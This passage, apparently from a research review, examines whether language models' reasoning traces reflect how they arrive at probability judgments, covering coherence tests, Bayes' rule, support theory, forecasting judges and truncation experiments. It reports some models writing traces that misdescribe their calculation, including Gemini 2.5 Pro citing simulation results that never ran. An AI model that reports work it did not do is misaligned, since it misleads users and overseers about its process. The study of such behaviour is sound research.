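Kamath and colleagues did not test this connection. One could test it by comparing repeated samples of the same item to see whether traces with more alternatives, or likelier ones, end in lower probability estimates. They should if models fit support theory, a psychological account in which spelling out the alternatives to an event makes the event seem less likely.

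One suitable regression, fitted separately for each model, would be

yᵢᵣ = αᵢ + βAᵢᵣ + γSᵢᵣ + δLᵢᵣ + εᵢᵣ

Here yᵢᵣ is the model's answer in sample r of item i. Aᵢᵣ is the number of alternatives in the trace, Sᵢᵣ is their average likelihood as judged by people who have not seen the model's answer, and Lᵢᵣ is the length of the trace. Each item has its own baseline αᵢ, and εᵢᵣ is the variation the other terms don't explain. β is negative if answers tend to be lower when the trace has more alternatives, and γ is negative if they tend to be lower when the alternatives are likelier.

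The separate baselines matter because items differ both in how many alternatives their traces name and in their answers. If every trace about the tyre named three alternatives and ended at 88, and every trace about the pale girl named five and ended at 12, then without the baselines each extra alternative would appear to lower the answer by 38 points. But nothing varies within either item, so there would be no evidence that naming one more alternative in a trace about the tyre lowers the answer.

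With 210 items and 30 samples of each, there should be up to 6,300 traces to analyse for each model whose traces are open. The main obstacle is that the answers vary too little. If a model gives 85 every time it rates an item, that item adds nothing to the estimates of β and γ. Rounding can also hide small differences. The most useful items would be those on which the model's answers vary most.

Even a clearly negative β would not establish that the alternatives lowered the number. The prompt might incline the model towards a low number, and that inclination could also lead it to write more alternatives. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that adds or removes alternatives.

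### Longer traces for items that divide people

Length is the easiest property of a trace to measure, since it needs no coding and often no access to the text. Kamath and colleagues correlated the average length of each model's traces for each ProbCOPA item with the spread of people's ratings for that item and with the time people took to respond. The table gives Spearman's ρ.

| Model | Trace length and spread of human ratings | Trace length and human response time |
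|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| All models together | 0.44 | 0.23 |

Grok 4.1 Fast is missing because it returned no information about its reasoning. For Claude, the researchers used total output tokens because the provider does not report trace length separately.

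Most of the models tended to write longer traces about items on which people disagreed more, though the strength of the relationship varied greatly. This could happen even if people and models judge the items in entirely different ways. For example, people may disagree about the story of the pale girl because it leaves them to imagine different families and illnesses, and a model may write a long trace about it because there are many outcomes to list. The ambiguity would then produce both the disagreement and the length, whether or not listing the outcomes affected the probability the model gave.

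An item's position on the scale could have a similar effect. People disagree most about items in the middle, and a model may write more when an effect is neither obviously likely nor obviously unlikely. Comparing items with similar median ratings could show whether people still disagree more about those with longer traces.

The correlations with response time are lower, and Kamath and colleagues conclude that the relation between trace length and people's cognitive effort is much less clear. But response time is a noisy measure of effort, and even human disagreement correlated with it at only 0.31. With 210 items, correlations of this size have a margin of error of roughly 0.13 either way, so Qwen3's 0.25 is not clearly lower than the 0.31 for human disagreement. Gemini 3's trace lengths, however, follow human disagreement much more closely than they follow response time.

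Response times include the time people spend reading, which adds noise. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports on a forced-choice test of abductive reasoning, which means finding the best explanation for some observations. Item length correlated with people's response time at 0.67. To remove this influence, the researchers predicted both response time and the number of reasoning tokens from item length, then correlated what was left over. For the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, a highly significant relationship remained. Kamath and colleagues adjusted for each participant's speed but not for item length, although their items are all short.

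Human and model effort can therefore rise together on some tasks. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which compares people and models on content moderation dilemmas, cautions against inferring from this that they use the same method. Systems that differ internally can still distribute their effort in similar ways if each adapts to the structure of the task.

A longer trace does not always mean that the model needed more reasoning. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) examined tasks with correct answers and found that models often reach the right answer well before the trace ends. Several models can also solve many of the problems that elicit long traces with little or no written reasoning. The paper concludes that trace length is a poor proxy for benchmark difficulty. In a probability judgment, a trace may likewise go on listing outcomes long after the estimate has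 stopped changing.

### Scores for reasoning in forecasts

Forecasting questions give a model more to work with than a ProbCOPA item does, so there is more reasoning to code. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, describe Prophet Arena, a benchmark in which models forecast events from the prediction market Kalshi. All models receive the same news sources and market prices. In one analysis, Claude Sonnet 4 acted as a judge and scored the models' reasoning from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

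- the choice of sources
- the extraction of evidence from them
- the way the reasoning combines and weights the evidence
- the treatment of uncertainty and counterarguments
- the fit between the reasoning and the final probabilities

The fit score is close to a test of sufficiency. A score of 5 requires every probability to follow mathematically from the evidence and its weights. A score of 3 means some probabilities seem arbitrary or only loosely connected to the evidence.

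The models scored similarly on sources, evidence and uncertainty, apart from a few weaker ones. They differed more in how they combined the evidence and in how well their probabilities fitted their reasoning. The table shows these two scores for some of the models, and their Brier scores (lower is better) on the benchmark.

| Model | Combining evidence | Fit with probabilities | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
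| GPT-5, high effort | 4.14 | 3.97 | 0.184 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 3.69 | 3.66 | 0.187 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 3.26 | 3.58 | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, reasoning | 2.93 | 3.39 | 0.194 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 3.19 | 3.67 | 0.197 |
| GPT-4o | 2.32 | 2.59 | 0.198 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.29 | 2.37 | 0.219 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that these two qualities are the main reasons some models forecast better than others. The results at the extremes of the table support this, but those in the middle do not. Models can evidently write much better-looking reasoning without making much better forecasts. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored more than a point higher than GPT-4o for fit, yet their forecasts were almost equally accurate. GPT-5's score for combining evidence rose by nearly a point from minimal to high effort, while its Brier score improved by less than the margin of error.

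The researchers checked the judge against people, who scored the reasoning behind 170 predictions without knowing which model had written it or how the judge had scored it. The human and judge scores differed by an average of 0.37 to 0.44 points, depending on the quality being scored. Over 94% of the human scores were within one point of the judge's.

These figures are less impressive if most scores fall in a narrow range. If the judge gave a 3 half the time and a 4 the other half, a rater who always wrote 4 would be within one point every time, with an average gap of 0.5. The real scores probably vary more, since the models' averages do. But Yang and colleagues report no kappa or similar statistic for this check, so it's hard to tell how much of the agreement goes beyond chance.

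Both the judge and the human raters could see the probabilities when they assessed how well the reasoning fit. It is easier to agree that a given 70% follows from some reasoning than to arrive at 70% from the reasoning alone. To test whether the reasoning is enough to determine the number, the raters would have to guess it before seeing it. Agreement between raters also doesn't show whether the reasoning influenced the forecast, and model judges often fail to identify the steps that matter.

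The judge scored responses to a separate prompt that asked for explicit reasoning, not the models' ordinary traces. This prompt changed no model's Brier score by more than 0.02 compared with the default prompt, and the researchers suggest that it mainly produced a structured summary. The judge's scores may therefore reflect how well the models can explain a forecast on request.

Such explanations can do little to narrow down the number, as a football match from the same study shows. Two models forecast a game between Real Madrid and the Saudi club Al Hilal, and the market gave Madrid a 74% chance of winning. Both models noted that Madrid had line-up problems and was adapting to a new coach or new tactics, and that Al Hilal would be without an important player. GPT-4o wrote that Madrid's problems made a draw slightly more likely and gave Madrid 70%. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that Al Hilal's weakness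 outweighed Madrid's problems and gave Madrid 79%. A reader could perhaps tell from the explanations which model gave Madrid the higher probability, but could not work out either figure.

### Base rates and reference classes

Forecasters are often advised to start with a reference class, a set of comparable past cases, and to use its base rate as a first estimate. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) counted how often people do something like this. They had GPT-4o score 55,463 rationales from a geopolitical forecasting tournament held between 2011 and 2015 for 60 patterns of reasoning.

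Causal reasoning appeared in 77% of the rationales, and statistical reasoning, which includes base rates and reference classes, in only 19%. Fewer than 1% broke the question down into smaller quantities to estimate. These shares are not a fair baseline for models, because the average rationale had only 60 words. A trace of several thousand words has much more room to mention a base rate, whether or not the model uses it.

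The study also measured how reliable model judges are. When Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the same rationales, its kappa with GPT-4o was 0.59 across all the patterns. Most changes to the prompt left at least 82% of GPT-4o's scores the same, but only 60% stayed the same when the researchers asked about one pattern at a time instead of all 60 together. They suggest that scoring related patterns together helps the model tell them apart. A reported share such as 19% therefore depends partly on how the researchers set up the judge.

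Karvetski and colleagues combined the scores into a single measure of quality, which correlated at 0.19 with the accuracy of individual forecasts. When people rated the same kind of rationale, their average ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the word count, although length had almost no relation to the accuracy of individual forecasts. Anyone who judges traces by eye could easily be swayed by length in the same way.

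*From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* examines where models get their base rates. Its forecasting agents have to state an initial probability and then adjust it for specific factors. One language model created categories for how agents calculated the initial probability, and another assigned each calculation to a category. On questions of the same type, the agents tended to use the same modelling method but with different data.

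Many agents assumed a particular probability distribution for future values, which requires an estimate of volatility, or how much the value typically moves. Some based this estimate on market prices, some on past movements and some on a deliberate mixture of the two.

The choice of data can change the result considerably. Suppose a share costs $100, and the question is whether it will cost more than $110 in a month. If the logarithm of the price follows a normal distribution with no drift, an annual volatility of 40% gives a probability of about 20%, and a volatility of 60% gives about 29%. A coder who recorded only the method would give the same code to a trace that used 40% and a trace that used 60%. If a trace stated both the method and the volatility, a reader could recalculate the initial probability exactly, which is rarely possible with a list of alternatives.

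Whether an agent's trace includes a base rate also depends on its instructions. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of environments for testing and training forecasting agents, includes guidance to "set the outside view first" by establishing a base rate and anchoring the initial estimate there. If an agent given this guidance begins its traces with base rates, that shows it follows the guidance in what it writes, but not that it would begin there without the guidance or that its final probability depends on the base rate.

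## Inferring the process from patterns in the numbers

Different procedures for reaching a probability produce different patterns in the numbers, so a pattern can be evidence for or against the procedure that a trace describes. For example, if a trace starts from a base rate, researchers can test whether the base rate matters without editing the trace. They change the base rate in the prompt and check whether the final probability moves as far as the described procedure requires.

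Occasionally a single answer is enough to infer the calculation behind it. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, showed models a table of 300 batteries from two production lines and asked how likely a battery would be to keep most of its capacity if someone charged it slowly, whichever line it came from. Technicians had slow-charged mainly the older line's batteries, which also lasted better under slow charging. The overall share of slow-charged batteries that lasted, 132 out of 196, therefore overestimates this probability. The correct calculation weights each line's share by the line's size, which gives 0.54 × 0.791 + 0.46 × 0.386 = 0.605. DeepSeek V4-Pro answered 0.6735, which is 132/196 to four digits. The model almost certainly used the overall share, even if its trace described a better method.

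Researchers cannot tell how a model arrived at 80 for the highway item from that number alone, because many procedures can produce it. For such judgments, they need sets of related numbers. Even then, two procedures may produce the same pattern, so a good match between a procedure and the numbers shows only that the model answers as if it followed that procedure.

### Whether the numbers fit together

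If a model works out all its probabilities from one picture of the world, they should fit together. Suppose A is a rainy day and B is a cold one. Let a be the chance of a day that is only rainy, b the chance of one that is only cold, and c the chance of one that is both. Then P(A) = a + c, P(B) = b + c, P(A and B) = c, and P(A or B) = a + b + c, which gives

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = (a + c) + (b + c) − c − (a + b + c) = 0

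Suppose a model gives 0.5 for rainy, 0.6 for cold, 0.4 for both and 0.8 for either. Then 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.1, but this sum is 0 for any set of days, so no set of days could produce these four answers. If the model's traces describe counting the days of one typical year, its answers are inconsistent with that description.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 with 24 pairs of events, half about the weather and half about politics. The models had to reply with only a number, so they wrote no reasoning. The researchers combined the answers into several sums that should all equal zero. Some of these sums, like the one above, have equal numbers of added and subtracted terms. Others, such as P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B), have an extra added term.

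The models made much the same errors as people. Balanced sums were close to zero on average, sums with one extra added term were too high, and sums with two were higher still. Larger models erred less, but none was fully coherent. A model that answered 0.5 to everything would produce a more extreme version of this pattern, with sums of 0, 0.5 and 1. The pattern therefore suggests that something pulls every estimate towards 0.5.

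### Two accounts of the pull

Psychologists have two main explanations for this pull in people. In *probability theory plus noise*, which Costello and Watts proposed in 2014, a person recalls instances and counts how many are examples of the event, but misreads each one with probability d. If the event's underlying probability is p, an instance counts towards it either because it is an example and the person reads it correctly, or because it is not and the person misreads it. The average estimate is therefore

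p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = (1 − 2d)p + d

In the *Bayesian Sampler*, which Zhu, Sanborn and Chater proposed in 2020, the person reads the instances correctly but knows that a small sample is unreliable. They combine it with a prior belief centred on 0.5, as if they had also seen β imaginary instances for the event and β against. With x examples in N real instances, the estimate is (x + β) / (N + 2β), and its average is

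N/(N + 2β) × p + β/(N + 2β)

For example, with N = 10 and β = 1, an underlying probability of 0.9 becomes (9 + 1)/12, or about 0.83. A misreading rate of 1/12 gives the same result. The two accounts give the same average whenever d = β/(N + 2β), so one cannot distinguish them from the sums without further assumptions. In both accounts, each additional term raises a sum by d.

Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times and found that answers varied most when their average was near 0.5. The Bayesian Sampler predicts this, because the variance of its estimates is Np(1 − p)/(N + 2β)², which peaks at p = 0.5. But random misreading produces a similar peak. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian Sampler because next-word prediction can be described mathematically as a kind of Bayesian inference, but they acknowledge that their data do not show which account is correct.

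Neither account fits easily with the newer models' avoidance of middle values in ProbCOPA. With a d of 1/12, the average estimate cannot exceed 0.92, even for a certain event. A model that regularly answers 95 must have a d of at most 0.05, which leaves hardly any pull toward the middle to explain.

A difference in shrinkage cannot explain the ProbCOPA results on its own, even if people's ratings are the ones that shrink and so make models look extreme by comparison. If d is 0.2 for people and 0.02 for a model, an underlying 0.9 becomes 0.74 for people and 0.88 for the model, a gap of 14 points. An underlying 0.6 becomes 0.56 and 0.60, a gap of 4 points. The gap should therefore be widest for effects that are very likely or very unlikely, but in ProbCOPA the medians agreed there and diverged in between.

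### A newer test without reasoning

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B with its reasoning switched off. Each of 160 items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. For each label, they asked separately whether it applied, whether it did not, and whether one of the other two did. They derived Qwen's probabilities from its next-token probabilities for "yes" and "no".

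Since one label in three applies, coherent answers must average 1/3 for single labels and 2/3 for the other two forms. We can also calculate how a pull towards the middle would change these averages. The table uses d = 0.14, which matches Jev's average for single labels, so only the other two rows test the prediction.

| Question | Coherent average | Pull towards the middle | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
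| Is it X? | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Is it Y or Z? | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Is it not X? | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Jev's answers match the prediction for "Y or Z" but not for "not X", even though the two questions describe the same event. Qwen's averages are lower than predicted for every question. It leans towards "no", and in 196 of 480 cases it rejected both a statement and its negation.

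When Li and colleagues instead had Qwen write out its probabilities, the lean disappeared for single labels and reversed for negated ones. The written answers took only eight values, and 70% of the answers were either 0.05 or 0.95. The same model can therefore show different patterns depending on how researchers obtain the number, so it is risky to infer a single procedure from any one pattern.

### Listing the alternatives

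Since most ProbCOPA traces name other things that could have happened, it matters whether naming them changes a probability. In people it does, according to *support theory*, which Tversky and Koehler published in 1994. The theory applies to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support s, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

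Listing the possibilities that a description covers tends to increase its support, because people would otherwise overlook some of them. Suppose "traffic was worse than usual" has a support of 8 and "it was not" has a support of 2, so the judged probability of worse traffic is 0.8. If someone divides "it was not" into a quick clearance, drivers taking another road and a public holiday, with supports of 1.5, 1.5 and 1, its total support rises to 4. The judged probability of worse traffic then falls to 8/12, or 0.67, even though nothing about the accident has changed.

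The three-label items can test two predictions of support theory. First, when people judge three exclusive possibilities separately, their probabilities should add up to more than 1. Jev's added up to 1.14 on average, but Qwen's added up to only 0.71. Second, people should judge "Y or Z" more likely than "not X", because the first phrasing names the possibilities. Both systems instead gave "not X" the higher probability, Jev by 5 points and Qwen by 6.

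This is only weak evidence that listing alternatives in traces has no effect. Every question began with definitions of all three labels, so naming two of them again introduced no new alternatives. In the highway item, the model has to come up with the tow truck on its own, and neither system in this study wrote a trace where it could have done that.

### Coherence in models that reason

The models that Potash tested did reason before answering. The study's main check compares a direct answer with one that the model implies by splitting the question into cases. In one item, news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the reliability of one newspaper is unknown. The correct probability that the newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant's chance of closing is 0.114 if it is careful and 0.374 if it is careless, so the overall chance must be

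0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from its implied ones by only 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. Other models, such as Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were less consistent, and some of their contradictions persisted when Potash reworded the questions. Haiku's direct answers tended to be higher than its implied ones and Gemini's lower, so the models do not seem to all use the same shortcut. All seven models were nearly consistent when the prompt required only a simple calculation. They were less consistent when it used phrases such as "almost always correct", or when the claim was a chain of several linked statements.

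Longer reasoning was not associated with greater coherence. The two most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 16,900 and ranked third. Within each model, question wordings that led to more reasoning produced neither better nor worse agreement.

A contradiction between separate conversations does not prove that a trace misdescribes its own calculation. The model writes a new trace each time, so it may split a question into cases correctly but assume different numbers for them. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a large effect of this kind for forecasts. They looked for sets of answers that would let someone betting against the model win whatever happens. For example, if a model gives 0.6 and 0.5 to two outcomes of which exactly one will occur, a pair of bets at those prices costs 1.10 but returns exactly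 1, so whoever sells the pair to the model gains 0.10.

When the researchers asked the questions in separate chats, more than half of the scenarios allowed such bets for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked them in one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The models can evidently apply the rules, but they adjust later answers to earlier ones they can see. Coherence within a conversation is therefore poor evidence that the numbers came from one stable estimate.

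### Resemblance or Bayes' rule

Traces about how likely someone is to belong to a group often mention both how common the group is and how well the person fits it. Bayes' rule specifies how to combine the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(description | group) / P(description | not in group)

People often neglect the prior odds and judge by resemblance, which psychologists call the representativeness heuristic. Li and Rui (2024), in *Dual Traits in Probabilistic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, adapted a classic test of this. A model reads a description of Jason, one of 100 professors of computer science or the humanities, and gives the probability that he is a computer scientist. In one version, 75 of the professors are computer scientists, so the prior odds are 3. In the other, 25 are, so the prior odds are 1/3. The likelihood ratio depends only on the description, so it cancels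 when the first version's posterior odds are divided by the second's. If the model follows Bayes' rule, the result must be 9, however strongly the description points to computer science.

The test therefore does not depend on knowing the right answer to either version. When the description fitted both groups equally well, GPT-4o answered 0.75 and 0.25, an odds ratio of exactly 9. When the description resembled a computer scientist, GPT-4o answered 0.78 and 0.74, an odds ratio of 1.25. If 0.78 was right for the first version, Bayes' rule gives about 0.28 for the second. All six models tested had the same problem, with odds ratios between 1.2 and 2.6 for this description.

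Changing "indicate" to "compute" in the prompt was enough to make the models apply Bayes' rule. But when Li and Rui gave no base rates and asked which field a graduate student called Adam was in, stronger hints at first only led GPT-4o to acknowledge Bayes' rule, and its probabilities still depended on how closely Adam resembled students in each field. Under the most explicit prompt, the model did calculate step by step, but it assumed that 10% to 30% of students were in a field that it otherwise estimated at 2% to 4%. Someone who read only the text would have thought the number came from Bayes' rule.

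These models are now old, and reasoning has since made models much more accurate on problems that supply all the quantities. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight fictional classes of protein and gave models the prior probabilities, the exact behaviour of each experiment and its results. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), to measure how far a model's probabilities q were from the correct ones p. It is zero when they match. Five open models were far off after a few experiments when they answered without reasoning. The three that supported reasoning had divergences close to zero when they used it, and they set up Bayes' rule correctly in their traces.

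In a harder version, the correct probabilities have no simple formula, so one has to estimate them by random simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly wrote in its traces that a simulation was needed. But it could not run code, and some traces included results from simulations that never took place. Its probabilities were far from the correct ones. When Filbry and colleagues let it run Python, it wrote a working simulation and its probabilities were close to correct.

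For judgments like those about Jason, the evidence is less direct. In a guessing game about animals, Filbry and colleagues compared models' beliefs with those calculated by applying Bayes' rule to the models' own estimates of how well each answer fitted each animal. Reasoning made the models' beliefs much more consistent with Bayes' rule, and Gemma 4 31B's stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. But the game began with all the animals equally likely, so we can't tell from it whether reasoning stops models from neglecting a base rate.

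### Whether beliefs drift in a predictable direction

A long trace can also contain several beliefs before its conclusion. If the model weighs the considerations fairly at each step, nobody should be able to predict from the current belief whether the next step will raise or lower it. Suppose a forecaster at 0.6 expects a report that will move them to either 0.8 or 0.4. These must be equally likely, because if 0.8 were more likely, the forecaster should already be above 0.6. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a *martingale*.

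He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned this into a measure of how far models entrench their initial views. They fitted a line to many changes in belief:

change in belief = M × initial belief + constant + error

The slope M is the *Martingale Score*. It is zero on average for an ideal Bayesian reasoner and positive if high beliefs tend to rise relative to low ones.

Suppose a model starts with beliefs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on three questions and ends with 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The changes are −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and the initial beliefs differ from their mean by −0.3, 0 and 0.3. To get the slope, one multiplies these in pairs, adds them up and divides by the sum of the squared differences:

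M = (0.03 + 0 + 0.03) / (0.09 + 0 + 0.09) = 1/3

The researchers tested six models on forecasting questions, on opinions from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference would accept a scientific paper. The table gives the scores for step-by-step reasoning without a system prompt.

| Model | Forecasting | ChangeMyView | Paper review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
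| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

These slopes apply to single steps, so small values can add up over many steps. If beliefs move away from 0.5 at the forecasting average of 0.037, a belief of 0.60 reaches 0.64 after ten steps. At the ChangeMyView average of 0.103, it reaches 0.77.

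Two further system prompts had mixed effects. One encouraged the models to doubt their initial view, and the other told them to argue only for it. The instruction to argue one side raised GPT-4o's forecasting score from 0.002 to 0.090, as one would expect, but lowered its paper review score from 0.073 to −0.086. Across all conditions, the average score was 0.082 with this instruction, 0.075 with no system prompt and 0.072 with the encouragement to doubt. In an analysis that controlled for model and domain, entrenchment was higher under the one-sided instruction, but the reversal in paper review suggests that the score is also affected by other things.

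#### Whose beliefs the score measures

The beliefs that went into the score came from GPT-4o acting as a judge, not from the models' own statements. GPT-4o read each trace and assigned a probability after every step. Its instructions were to give its own assessment as an independent observer, not to estimate what the model believed. A positive score may therefore mean that one-sided text gradually persuades a reader, rather than that a model is entrenching its view.

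Two people's ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.88 and 0.72, and those of three other language models did so at about 0.75 to 0.78. This makes careless scoring an unlikely explanation, but all the judges could still drift in the same way as they read. Random errors by the judge would tend to hide entrenchment, because if the judge rates the initial belief too high, the following change will look too low, which makes the slope more negative.

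#### Whether sharpening can be proper

A model gets no new evidence during a trace, but it may start with a cautious guess and become surer as it works out what it already knows. In the example with a Martingale Score of 1/3, the model moved from 0.8 to 0.9 on one question. If such events happen 90% of the time, the move improves the expected Brier score from 0.10 to 0.09. If they happen 80% of the time, the move worsens it from 0.16 to 0.17. The Martingale Score is the same in both cases. It shows that the initial and later beliefs cannot both be well calibrated, but not which are miscalibrated.

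Outcomes can help to decide this. Across the forecasting setups, those with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores, so He and colleagues concluded that entrenchment harms accuracy. But the setups used different models and prompts, which may differ in other ways, and the relationship did not hold for paper review. Single updates also moved slightly towards the truth on average. Some of the drift may therefore be harmless sharpening, especially for DeepSeek-R1, which showed the least entrenchment and whose updates moved towards the truth more often than the other models' did.

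For someone reading a trace, whether the opening lines predict the final probability matters more than why they do. If they do, the reasoning in between may only defend the opening view. Testing whether that reasoning still affects the probability requires an intervention, such as forcing the model to answer early.

### Fitting a model of the whole process

The tests so far each look for one pattern. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) instead mathematically modeled every choice in a simple game. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time, and the other three show red half the time. The player presses one button per round for 2 to 15 rounds, while some buttons are temporarily unavailable, and then names the biased button, which is the only answer that counts.

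By Bayes' rule, each red multiplies the odds that the pressed button is the biased one by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each green multiplies them by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. In one game, button A showed 3 reds and 1 green, C showed 5 reds and 2 greens, and B and D each showed 1 red and 1 green. Multiplying these factors gives weights of 1.8³ × 0.2 = 1.17 for A, 1.8⁵ × 0.2² = 0.76 for C, and 0.36 each for B and D. Dividing each weight by their sum gives A a probability of 44% and C a probability of 29%.

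#### Gathering evidence and using it

A player can lose by pressing uninformative buttons or by drawing the wrong conclusion from good evidence. To separate these causes, the researchers calculated two win rates. The first is the rate for a perfect player, which is 68%. The second is the rate someone would achieve by applying Bayes' rule to the evidence a given player had collected. *Sampling loss* is the first rate minus the second, and *inference loss* is the second rate minus the player's actual win rate. The 46 people in the study lost 1.5 percentage points through sampling and 5.8 through inference, so they won about 61% of their games.

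Eight models played at low and high reasoning effort. High effort reduced their inference loss by 10.9 points on average, but their sampling loss by only 3.0. At high effort, they lost more through sampling (5.1 points) than through inference (2.9), the opposite of people. The amount of text does not explain why inference improved more than sampling. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote roughly 8,000 to 12,000 reasoning tokens in a sampling round and 2,000 to 5,000 for the final answer.

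#### The fitted parameters

The mathematical model starts from a perfect Bayesian player and adds ways of going wrong. It sums the evidence for each button with weights that depend on a memory parameter β, then converts the totals h into a final choice:

probability of naming button k ∝ ωₖ × exp(κ × hₖ)

| Parameter | What it describes | Usual change at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| β | Memory: 0 weights all rounds equally, positive values favour recent rounds, negative values favour early ones | Closer to 0 |
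| κ | How firmly the final answer follows the evidence | Higher |
| m | How strongly the evidence guides which button to press | Slightly higher |
| γ | Tendency to press the same button again | Lower |
| ω | Preference for certain letters regardless of evidence | Partly reduced |
| θ | Avoidance of unavailable buttons | Often higher |

If β is 0 and there are no letter preferences, a player with κ = 1 names each button with a probability equal to the chance that it is the biased one, so they would name A 44% of the time in the game described above. With κ = 2 this rises to 62%, and with a very high κ they always name A. Differences in κ accounted for 63% of the variation in inference loss between models. The fitted model also predicted new choices by people and models better than their usual letter frequencies did, but almost any rule that used the evidence should do so too.

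The researchers print two traces by gpt-oss-20b for the game above. The low-effort trace mentions only that C was red twice, which describes the first two rounds, and the model names C. This fits the negative β they found for the model at low effort. In the high-effort trace, the model counts every outcome and names A, the correct choice under Bayes' rule.

But in the high-effort trace, the model picks the button with the highest share of reds, 3 out of 4 for A against 5 out of 7 for C, instead of applying Bayes' rule. This method often gives the right answer but can fail badly. It ranks a button with one red in one press above a button with nine reds in ten, although Bayes' rule favours the second by a factor of 22. Choices that look nearly Bayesian can therefore come from a cruder method, which here is visible in the trace but would not be visible in the fitted parameters.

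#### The check against activations

Guiomar and colleagues also recorded gpt-oss-20b's activations as it played 50 games at each effort level. They averaged the activations over the last five tokens of each trace and trained probes to predict the button it chose. The probes explained over 80% of the variation at either effort level, but failed when trained at one level and tested at the other.

For one game, they then tracked which button's typical activations were closest to the activations in each round. The evidence switched from favouring C to favouring A around round 11. At high effort, the activations moved away from C in round 12, passed through B and stayed near A from round 14. At low effort, they stayed near C throughout. Both paths resemble what the fitted model predicts.

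The result comes from a single game, and the researchers describe the link as correlational. The probes may also have detected little more than the text. The two printed traces end by naming the chosen letter, so the last five tokens probably contain the answer. The tracking also used one of the network's earliest layers, where activations still largely reflect the words of the input. Averaging over tokens from before the model first names a button would better test whether the network tracks the evidence itself.

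## Removing the reasoning, cutting it short and resampling it

Patterns in a model's probability judgments can show that it answers as if it followed some procedure, but not whether its written reasoning affected those answers. To test that, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the judgments change. They can do this without writing any reasoning themselves, by removing some or all of the model's text or by having the model write it again.

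### How the three tests work

To get a *forced answer* for the highway item, researchers begin the model's reply with the markers that open and close the reasoning, with nothing between them, and then the start of the answer field. The model continues as if it had finished reasoning, so it writes a number. The researchers sample many answers this way, or read the probabilities of the possible next tokens, and compare the results with the numbers from ordinary runs.

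*Truncation* starts from a complete trace. The researchers keep the first tenth, add the closing marker and make the model answer. They repeat this with the first two tenths, the first three, and so on. The answers form a curve showing what number the model would give if it had to stop reasoning at each point.

*Resampling* also keeps only the opening of a trace, but the model then writes its own continuation before it answers. Researchers draw perhaps 50 continuations from the same point to get a distribution of final numbers. They then add the next step of the original trace and draw another 50. The difference between the two distributions estimates the effect of that step.

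Truncation and resampling can give different results for the same sentence. Suppose the highway trace stops after describing cars queuing behind a blocked lane. If the model has to answer at this point, it gives 90. If it can continue, it nearly always mentions the tow truck and ends at 80. Adding the original sentence about the tow truck therefore lowers the immediate answer from 90 to 80 but hardly changes the resampled answers, because the model would have written something similar anyway.

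### A forecaster without its trace

The forced-answer experiment in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* used Eternis-Forecaster 32B, which its developer trained for forecasting. The model reads a question about an event, often with summaries of news articles, then names the most likely outcome in a few words and gives the probability that this answer is correct. One question asks where a rapper charged with a terror offence will have an initial court hearing. The researchers ran every question ten times with reasoning and ten times without.

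| Question set | Questions | Correlation of confidence with and without reasoning | Forced answer matches the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenForesight test set | 302 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Al Jazeera, late 2025 | 491 | 0.87 | 64% |
| Al Jazeera, early 2026 | 330 | 0.78 | 56% |

The correlations are Spearman's ρ between each question's average confidence with reasoning and its average without. The averages were also close in size, so reasoning didn't make the model more or less confident overall. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points on the test set and by less on the other two sets.

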